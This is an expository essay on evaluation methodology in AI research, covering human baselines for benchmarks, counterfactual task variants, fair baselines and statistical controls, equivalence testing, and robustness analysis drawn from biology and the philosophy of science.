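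FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, arranged a competition in which about forty mathematicians and strong students attempted 23 of them. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours, with internet access but no generative AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compared their results with those of o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark.

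| How the score is calculated | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Problems solved by at least one team | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, weighted to match the full benchmark's difficulty | about 30% | about 37% |
| At least one team, weighted the same way | 52% | about 37% |

The model's 22% looks poor on its own, respectable next to the average team's 19%, and weak next to the teams' combined score of 35%. Both human figures are imperfect. No team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a well-balanced team could do. People get eight attempts in the combined score, while the model gets only one. If each of eight teams independently had a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

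Epoch AI suggested that the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark lay between 30% and 50%, roughly the two weighted figures. But it also cast doubt on the weighting, noting that the same method predicts a score of about 37% on the full benchmark for o4-mini, which actually scored 19%. If the weighting overstated people's scores by the same factor, the human range would be about 15% to 27%.

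The teams also had less than 12 minutes per problem, though members could divide up the problems. Epoch AI thinks the teams might have done substantially better with more time. The comparison therefore supports the claim that o4-mini was competitive with these teams under these rules, but it doesn't establish whether o4-mini was better than mathematicians in general.

Comparing an AI agent with the best human result can mislead even when only two people attempt the task. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build other AI agents, had two people attempt each task, and its agent trailed the better of the two on most tasks. If all three were equally good and their scores varied at random, the agent would still trail the better person two-thirds of the time. *AppSci-Bench* also reports that neither the agent nor the people were consistently ahead.

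The people in that comparison could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The comparison is therefore useful for deciding whether to give a task to an agent or to an employee who also has AI, but it does not measure what people can do without AI. METR faced a similar problem with its RE-Bench tasks, where it set the threshold for success at the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of METR's time-horizon paper, notes that these people had AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Higher scores would raise the threshold and make the models look less capable.

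Sampling can also bias estimates of how long people take. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimates the difficulty of online mathematics puzzles from the times of the five fastest solvers of each. These people are much faster than a typical qualified solver, and some recent ones may have used AI.

Incentives seem to matter less, at least for short questions. *ChatBench* (2025) compared a pilot study that paid for correct answers with one that did not. Average accuracy was slightly higher with payment in 19 of 27 comparisons. Payment also gives people a reason to cheat, but the study found no sign of it.

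### The same skill under unfamiliar rules

A model can outscore people because it has seen similar questions in training. To check for this, researchers can change a rule of the task but still test the same skill. A model that understands addition, for instance, should also be able to add in base 9, where 15 + 14 is 30 because 5 + 4 leaves 0 and carries 1.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared language models on ordinary tasks and altered versions of this kind. Scores fell substantially on the altered tasks but mostly stayed above chance. The models therefore had some general ability, but part of their usual performance depended on familiar conditions. The study also used comprehension checks, which test whether a model has understood the new rule by asking a simpler question. For base 9, such a question could be which number follows 8. If a model passes the check but fails the task,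 misunderstanding the rule is a less likely explanation. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did worse on the altered tasks.

A fall in the score does not by itself show that a model was reciting, because people also do worse under unfamiliar rules. A fairer measure subtracts the human loss:

excess loss = (model's usual score − model's altered score) − (people's usual score − people's altered score)

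If a model falls from 95% to 60% and people fall from 90% to 75%, the excess loss is 35 − 15 = 20 points.

### The dispute over analogies

In a dispute over letter-string analogies, researchers made this comparison with people. In a typical problem, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the solver has to say what *ijkl* changes to. The usual answer is *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve a wide range of text-based analogies without any examples, and they took this as evidence of a general capacity for analogy.

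*Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 on altered versions of the problems, some with larger gaps between the letters, and argued that the results might not support the original claim. It also gave the new problems to people as a positive control, to check that the problems were valid, because we could learn nothing about GPT-3 from a problem that nobody can solve.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell went further by rearranging the alphabet or replacing its letters with symbols. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that 136 people averaged 75.3% in Lewis and Mitchell's experiments, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People's most common mistake, about 39% of their errors, was to apply a different rule from the intended one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*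 (2024) describes the comprehension checks Lewis and Mitchell used for the rearranged alphabets.

One objection is that the altered problems test counting as well as analogy. Suppose the rule is to move the last letter two places along. In the ordinary alphabet, a model may have learned that *n* comes two places after *l*. In a rearranged alphabet, it has to find *l* in the given list and count two places from there. A model that could solve the analogy but counted badly would fail, and a comprehension check that tested only the next letter might not reveal the counting problem. A cleaner test would let the model look up positions with a short program, leaving only the analogy to solve.

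Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials, and presented evidence that language models can also solve the altered problems. The low scores are still good evidence that the models did worse than people on these versions of the test. They are weaker evidence about analogy, because the altered problems also require a second skill and so no longer test analogy alone.

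### Unfamiliar programming languages

Some newer models also fall back on familiar rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to change a key rule in standard problems. The fine-tuned models in the study tended to ignore the new rule and reason from the original one.

A recent test of stronger models produced a much larger gap, which later shrank. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) took 80 programming problems that the best models solve perfectly in Python and asked for solutions in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The highest score in any language was 11.2%, or 9 of the 80 problems, all from the easiest group. Giving models eight attempts instead of one hardly helped, and Sharma and Chopra described the result as a "real capability ceiling".

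In their follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave models a workspace for editing files and running code. GPT-5.4 then solved nearly everything, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study.

| What GPT-5.4 could use | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The language's documentation | 0% to 2.5%, depending on the language |
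| Documentation and up to five rounds of feedback from running its code | 0% to 11.2%, depending on the language |
| A coding harness with files, a command line and a lasting workspace | 99.7% on average, in four of the five languages |

Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes other programs. A model that knows Python well can write a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, which avoids most of the difficulty of writing Brainfuck directly. The last row shows that the low scores in the first study were not a limit on the problems GPT-5.4 could solve in these languages, but because of this workaround, it does not show that the model had become fluent in them.

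The follow-up changed the tools, but it also used agents, which can keep testing and revising their work for longer. The new setup did not help every model equally, as Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3% of the problems. The models ran in three different harnesses, which may explain some of the differences between their results.

The obscure languages are also difficult by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, so the fall from 100% to 11.2% reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Testing programmers who know Python but have never seen Brainfuck could help separate the two. If they had the same documentation and could not run any code, their scores would indicate how much of the fall to expect from anyone new to the language.

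## How to judge a baseline, and what agreement between methods shows

A good baseline changes only the assumption under test and keeps everything else that affects the score the same. Switching from Python to Brainfuck doesn't meet this standard because it changes more than that assumption. The researcher has also tuned a good baseline as carefully as the method it is compared with, and the comparison passes a positive and a negative control.

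### Making the comparison fair

A baseline can differ from the original in ways the researcher did not intend. Suppose a random network's activations are a tenth the size of the trained network's. Researchers often add a penalty, λ‖w‖², on a probe's weights w to keep it from overfitting. To produce the same output from activations a tenth the size, a probe needs weights ten times as large, which makes the penalty 100 times as large. If the researcher uses the same λ for both networks, the probe on the random network will tend to do worse even if both sets of activations contain the same information. She can avoid this by scaling both sets to a common size before training the probes.

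A baseline should match the original on nuisance features, which affect the score but are irrelevant to the claim, such as the length of a prompt edit or the number of connections in a circuit. But a researcher can also match too much. To test a steering direction, she should compare it with random directions that change the activations by the same amount. If she instead strengthened each random direction until the model misbehaved as often as it did with the original, she would remove the difference she wanted to measure. A null baseline must also lack the property being tested, and Korznikov's partly trained decoders did not clearly meet this condition.

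Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose each method's score varies at random from one setting to the next, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If a researcher reports the best of 20 settings for her own method but runs the rival only once, her method will seem to win by about 1.9 points on average. If she reports the best of five settings for the rival, the false lead shrinks to about 0.7. Choosing the settings on separate data removes the part of the lead that comes from luck. But some settings really are better than others, and the rival benefits from these only if she searches equally hard for them.

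The researcher should also test the comparison as a whole. For a negative control, she can substitute another random network for the trained one and repeat the analysis many times. With a 5% threshold, no more than about 5% of these runs should show a significant difference. For a positive control, she can plant an effect of the smallest size that would matter and count how often the comparison detects it, since detecting an obvious effect would show only that the software works.

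### When a study finds no difference

In the experiment with film reviews, probes for sentiment did not do detectably better on BERT than on random networks. This does not show that they did equally well on both, because a small enough study will usually fail to detect a difference even when there is one.

An equivalence test checks whether any difference is small. The researcher first states a margin, δ, below which she would consider a difference unimportant. An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least δ in one direction or the other, and looks for evidence against both possibilities. With a 5% threshold for each, she can conclude that the two are equivalent if

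−δ < lower end of the 90% confidence interval, and upper end < δ

The interval is 90% because that leaves 5% at each end, one end for each possibility. The table shows four invented comparisons of a trained network with a random baseline, using a margin of 2 points.

| Difference in accuracy | 90% interval | Evidence of a difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 to 5 | No | Not shown |
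| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | Yes | No |

Two of these studies would report "no significant difference", but only the one with the narrow interval shows that any difference is small. A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter, as with the interval from 0.6 to 1.8.

Showing that two methods are equivalent often takes more data than researchers expect. Suppose a researcher tests two probes on separate sets of 1,000 sentences, and each probe is right about 80% of the time. The 90% interval extends about 2.9 points either side of the observed difference in accuracy, so she could not show equivalence within 2 points even if the two scores were identical. She would need more than 2,100 sentences per probe to have any chance of showing it, and about 6,900 to have an 80% chance if the probes really were equally accurate.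 Testing both probes on the same sentences usually reduces these numbers.

A confidence interval lets readers apply their own margin. For the new recruits in METR's second study, the interval ran from 15% less time with AI to 9% more. Someone who only cares about changes of 20% or more can conclude that AI made no important difference on the tasks in the study, but someone who cares about changes of 10% can't. The interval accounts only for random variation, so neither reader can use it to draw conclusions about the tasks that developers held back.

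The researcher should set the margin before seeing the results, based on the purpose of the study. A difference of 1 percentage point in accuracy may not matter in a study of what a probe can decode. But if a medical system's error rate differs by 1 percentage point between men and women, the group with the higher rate has 10,000 extra errors per million patients.

### Robust theorems in biology

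A finding that beats a fair baseline may still depend on the method that produced it. Researchers therefore try several methods and treat agreement between them as confirmation. Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about when this is justified.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists use simplified models instead, and often cannot tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. Levins's solution, which he summarized as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", was to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, the result is what he called a "robust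 theorem".

One of his robust theorems was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from three models, one with two separate habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and a simple genetic model.

He also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two models implied that a species that can grow faster will have a smaller average population. One was the standard equation for population growth,

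dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the population, r is its rate of growth and K is the number the environment can support. The other was a model of many predators and prey that had no K. But in both models a high r also makes an overlarge population crash faster, a side effect that nobody had intended when defining r. If predators remove a fraction p of the population, adding −px to the equation, the population in a constant environment settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, increasing r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800.

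In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Levins's reasoning. If at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But Orzack and Sober argued that a shared implication is no evidence if every model is false, or if nobody knows whether any is true. Biologists turn to robustness when all their models are simplified, and therefore false, so it seems to fail in the cases where they need it.

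Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied that a robust theorem makes a more modest claim than Orzack and Sober supposed. His example is the Volterra principle, which concerns a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, prey V and predators P change according to

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

where r is the prey's growth rate, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, b is how efficiently they turn prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. The average populations are V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so prey become more common and predators rarer. For example, if a = 0.1, b = 0.5, r = 1 and m = 0.5, both populations average 10. If the pesticide changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.7, prey rise to 14 and predators fall to 8.

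The populations in this model also oscillate forever, but they no longer do so once the environment can support only a limited number of prey. The pesticide's effect remains after this change, and also when there is a limit on how much each predator can eat. Modellers then look for the shared feature of the models that produces the effect, interpret it as a claim about real animals, and test how far they can alter the models before the effect disappears. The result is a conditional theorem that, other things being equal, the pesticide will favour the prey if predators and prey control each other's numbers in a certain way.

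According to Weisberg, robustness analysis can be used to discover such theorems but not to confirm them. We trust them because this kind of mathematics has successfully described real populations before. To apply a theorem to lynx and hares, a biologist still needs evidence that the two species control each other's numbers in the way the theorem assumes.

Suppose four designs of sparse autoencoder all find a direction for "France" in a neural network. All four designs are based on the assumption that the network represents features as directions, so their agreement gives little support to that assumption. It does support the claim that if the assumption is true, "France" is one of the network's features.

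### How shared flaws weaken agreement

Levins's opponents considered models that imply a result with certainty. Experiments and interpretability methods only provide evidence that makes a result more or less likely, so probability better describes how strongly their agreement supports it.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) sets out a calculation that the philosopher William Wimsatt offered in 1981. If each of n methods misleads us with probability p₀, independently of the others, all of them mislead us with probability p₀ⁿ. For three methods with p₀ = 0.3, this is 0.027. This is not the probability that a finding is false after three methods agree on it, which also depends on how plausible the finding was beforehand and how often the methods report true findings.

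Suppose a finding is as likely to be true as false, and a method reports it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Reports from three independent methods with these same probabilities multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which makes the finding about 96% likely. But if the three methods share a flaw that makes them always right or wrong together, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

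Real cases usually fall between fully independent and fully shared errors. Suppose that when the finding is false, there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes every method report it. Otherwise the methods err independently, at a rate that keeps each method's overall chance of reporting a false finding at 30%. If the finding is true, each method independently misses it 10% of the time.

| Methods that agree | Independent errors | 5% chance of a shared flaw | Always right or wrong together |
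|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 (75%) | 3 to 1 (75%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| 3 | 27 to 1 (96%) | 11 to 1 (92%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 (over 99.9%) | 7 to 1 (87%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |

A small chance that the methods share a flaw more than halves the odds from three agreements, and it makes ten agreements weaker evidence than three. If ten methods each miss a true finding one time in ten, all ten will report it only 35% of the time. If the finding is false, the shared flaw makes all ten report it 5% of the time, and separate mistakes almost never do. The odds from ten agreements are therefore about 7 to 1. When imperfect methods agree perfectly, a researcher should suspect a shared flaw.

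### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong standard for deciding whether methods are different enough. He illustrates this with Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown saw it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant and thought it might be peculiar to that pollen, which was unusually large and cylindrical. He then saw it in other kinds of pollen and later in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments were far from independent, because Brown suspended the particles in water each time, and a peculiarity of water or of his method of suspension could have affected every result.

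The experiments were still worth doing because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Testing other pollen showed that the motion wasn't due to the peculiar shape of the first pollen's particles, and testing minerals showed that it wasn't due to a vital force in living matter. The physicist Jean Perrin later used a long series of such results to argue that unseen molecules in the liquid caused the motion by striking the particles. On Schupbach's account, getting the same result with a new method adds support when that result is very likely if the favoured hypothesis is true but very unlikely if some remaining rival is true.

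Suppose three saliency maps mark the outline of a bird. The classifier may rely on the outline, or the maps may trace edges in any image while the classifier relies on something else. Say we give these explanations probabilities of 50% and 40%, and leave 10% for anything we have not thought of. The table shows how likely two possible results are under each explanation, and the probability that the classifier relies on the outline given each result.

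| New result | If the classifier relies on the outline | If the maps only trace edges | If something else is true | Probability that the classifier relies on the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fourth map of the same kind marks the outline | 95% | 95% | 50% | 52% |
| Blurring the outline lowers the classifier's score | 95% | 5% | 50% | 87% |

The fourth map barely helps, because both explanations predict it. The blurring test raises the probability to 87% by nearly eliminating the main rival explanation. Such a test helps more when the rival explanation was plausible and fitted the earlier results well. For example, rerunning a circuit search with new seeds rules out an unlucky sample of prompts, but that matters little if there was no good reason to suspect one.

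This account also has a practical weakness, because a researcher can design a test only against rival explanations that someone has thought of. In the example, explanations that nobody has thought of still have a probability of about 9% after the blurring test.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply the idea of robustness to methods that explain neural networks. They require different methods to give similar explanations of the same prediction, but also to give different explanations when the networks or predictions differ. Let X and X̂ be the explanations from two methods, φ a translation that puts them in the same format and d a measure of distance. For predictions *i* and *j*, the requirements are

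d(X(*i*), φ(X̂(*i*))) is small

d(X(*i*), φ(X̂(*j*))) is large if *i* and *j* are very different

The condition on different predictions guards against methods that agree because neither responds to the network. If two methods both highlight the dog in a photograph, their agreement means little unless they highlight something else when the classifier relies on something other than the dog. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions because two different inputs can sometimes have the same explanation.

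Schuster and Boge also require each method to be consistent on its own before anyone compares it with others. Many saliency maps fail this requirement because they look much the same for trained and random networks. The study is purely conceptual, and Schuster and Boge acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how often explanations that meet all these conditions are correct.

### When one method disagrees

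A finding that disappears under another method may be an artefact. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed a bag-shaped membrane that biologists called the mesosome. Later work found that it appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways. Schupbach cites it as a case where the failure to reproduce a finding with other methods exposed an artefact of the preparation.

A failure to establish robustness can also expose the assumption that produces a result, as when Levins added predators to the equation for population growth. In their handbook chapter *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) therefore count such a failure as a useful outcome.

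Sometimes the method that disagrees is the one that is wrong, so how much its result matters depends on how accurate it is. Suppose three independent methods have raised the odds of a finding to 27 to 1, and a fourth does not report it. If the fourth method is as good as the others, it fails to report 10% of true findings and 70% of false ones. The lack of a report then divides the odds by 7, leaving about 4 to 1, or a probability of 79%. If the fourth method is a poor one that reports 35% of true findings and 30% of false ones, the odds fall only to about 25 to 1.

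A positive control can show whether a method that fails to find a mechanism is a poor one. If the method cannot find a mechanism that someone has planted in a network, its failure to find one elsewhere is weak evidence that none exists. The researcher should give the same test to the methods that agree with her. Otherwise she can blame every disagreement on a poor method, and no result will count against her claim.

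Two methods may also disagree because they answer different questions. For example, integrated gradients gave credit to both thermometers, but refitting the model without one of them gave the missing thermometer no credit. Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods with the same aim, so they would not compare an account of what drives a network's predictions in general with an account of a single prediction. This restriction is reasonable, but researchers should state each method's aim before running it, because almost any two methods differ enough that someone could later claim they had different aims.

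Disagreement can even support a hypothesis that predicts it. Brownian motion changed with the temperature of the liquid and the size of the particles, as expected if molecules were striking the particles. Similarly, if a network learned a skill late in training, evidence of that skill should be missing from early checkpoints.

### Choosing the specifications

In a multiverse analysis, someone has to decide which specifications are defensible. A researcher can make a finding look robust by including many minor variations of a method that supports it, or fragile by including methods nobody would trust.

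Mahale took all of his options from published implementations, which limits the researcher's freedom but also brings in any mistake that is common in the field. Critics of the finding could propose specifications too, since they have a reason to think of rival explanations. A third option is to give several teams the same data and question and let each choose its own analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that when researchers tried this in neuroscience, the teams reached different results. The paper accepts that researchers may choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, but recommends that they report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

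Researchers should report every method they try, because leaving some out can reverse the evidence. Suppose a finding starts at 50% likely, and a researcher tests it with five independent methods like those in the earlier example. Three support the finding and two don't. Each success multiplies the odds by 3 and each failure divides them by 7, so the odds become 27/49, or about 0.55 to 1. The finding is now 36% likely. If she publishes only the three successes, readers will calculate 96%.

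Preregistration makes selective reporting harder. A researcher publishes her hypotheses, specifications and criteria for success before she runs the analysis, so readers can see if she later leaves something out. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Psychologists adopted both practices after many well-known findings failed to replicate.

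Preregistration has limits, especially in AI research. A registered plan can still commit a researcher to a bad baseline. In a clinical trial, the data do not exist when the researchers register their plan, but anyone studying a public language model can run the analysis privately, see what works and then register it. Predictions registered before a model's release would be more convincing. A researcher could also ask someone else to withhold part of the data until she has registered her plan.

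### Cost and exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of these baselines need little computation, even for large models. Rotating activations, randomising a block or shuffling a probe's labels takes at most one extra pass of the data through the network. Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty of a result by resampling activations they have already saved.

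Baselines take much more compute when the method needs training. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens. Twenty null versions, the fewest that can give a p-value below 0.05, would take 10 billion tokens for a single layer of a single model. Research groups could share this work by publishing null scores for widely used models, provided that others used the same data and settings. A researcher with enough compute for only three null runs can still report the gap between the real and null scores and how much the null runs varied, without a p-value.

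The paper exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work aims to generate hypotheses, not test them. There is a good case for this. A researcher browsing an autoencoder's latents for something odd does not yet have a claim, so she cannot say what a baseline should lack. Requiring full controls for every idea would also discourage exploration.

Others worry that exploration too often replaces testing. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos's criticism that parts of the field build intuitions instead of forming hypotheses that evidence could refute. Heatmaps and pictures of what a neuron responds to may help a researcher think without committing her to any prediction. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can help evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

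Both views are easier to accept if the exemption applies to individual claims rather than to whole papers. A paper can report "we noticed this latent and think it may track deception" without a null baseline, but it needs one to claim "this latent tracks deception." The test of that claim should also use new data, because a latent picked from thousands as the best match will fit the original texts partly by luck.

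Lee and colleagues show how an exploratory observation can become a test. A translation model has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor" in Spanish, and a researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine. In her data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be responding to the profession or to the person's gender. Only a response to the profession would suggest bias in the model. She can test which it is by adding sentences about men who aren't doctors and doctors who aren't men.
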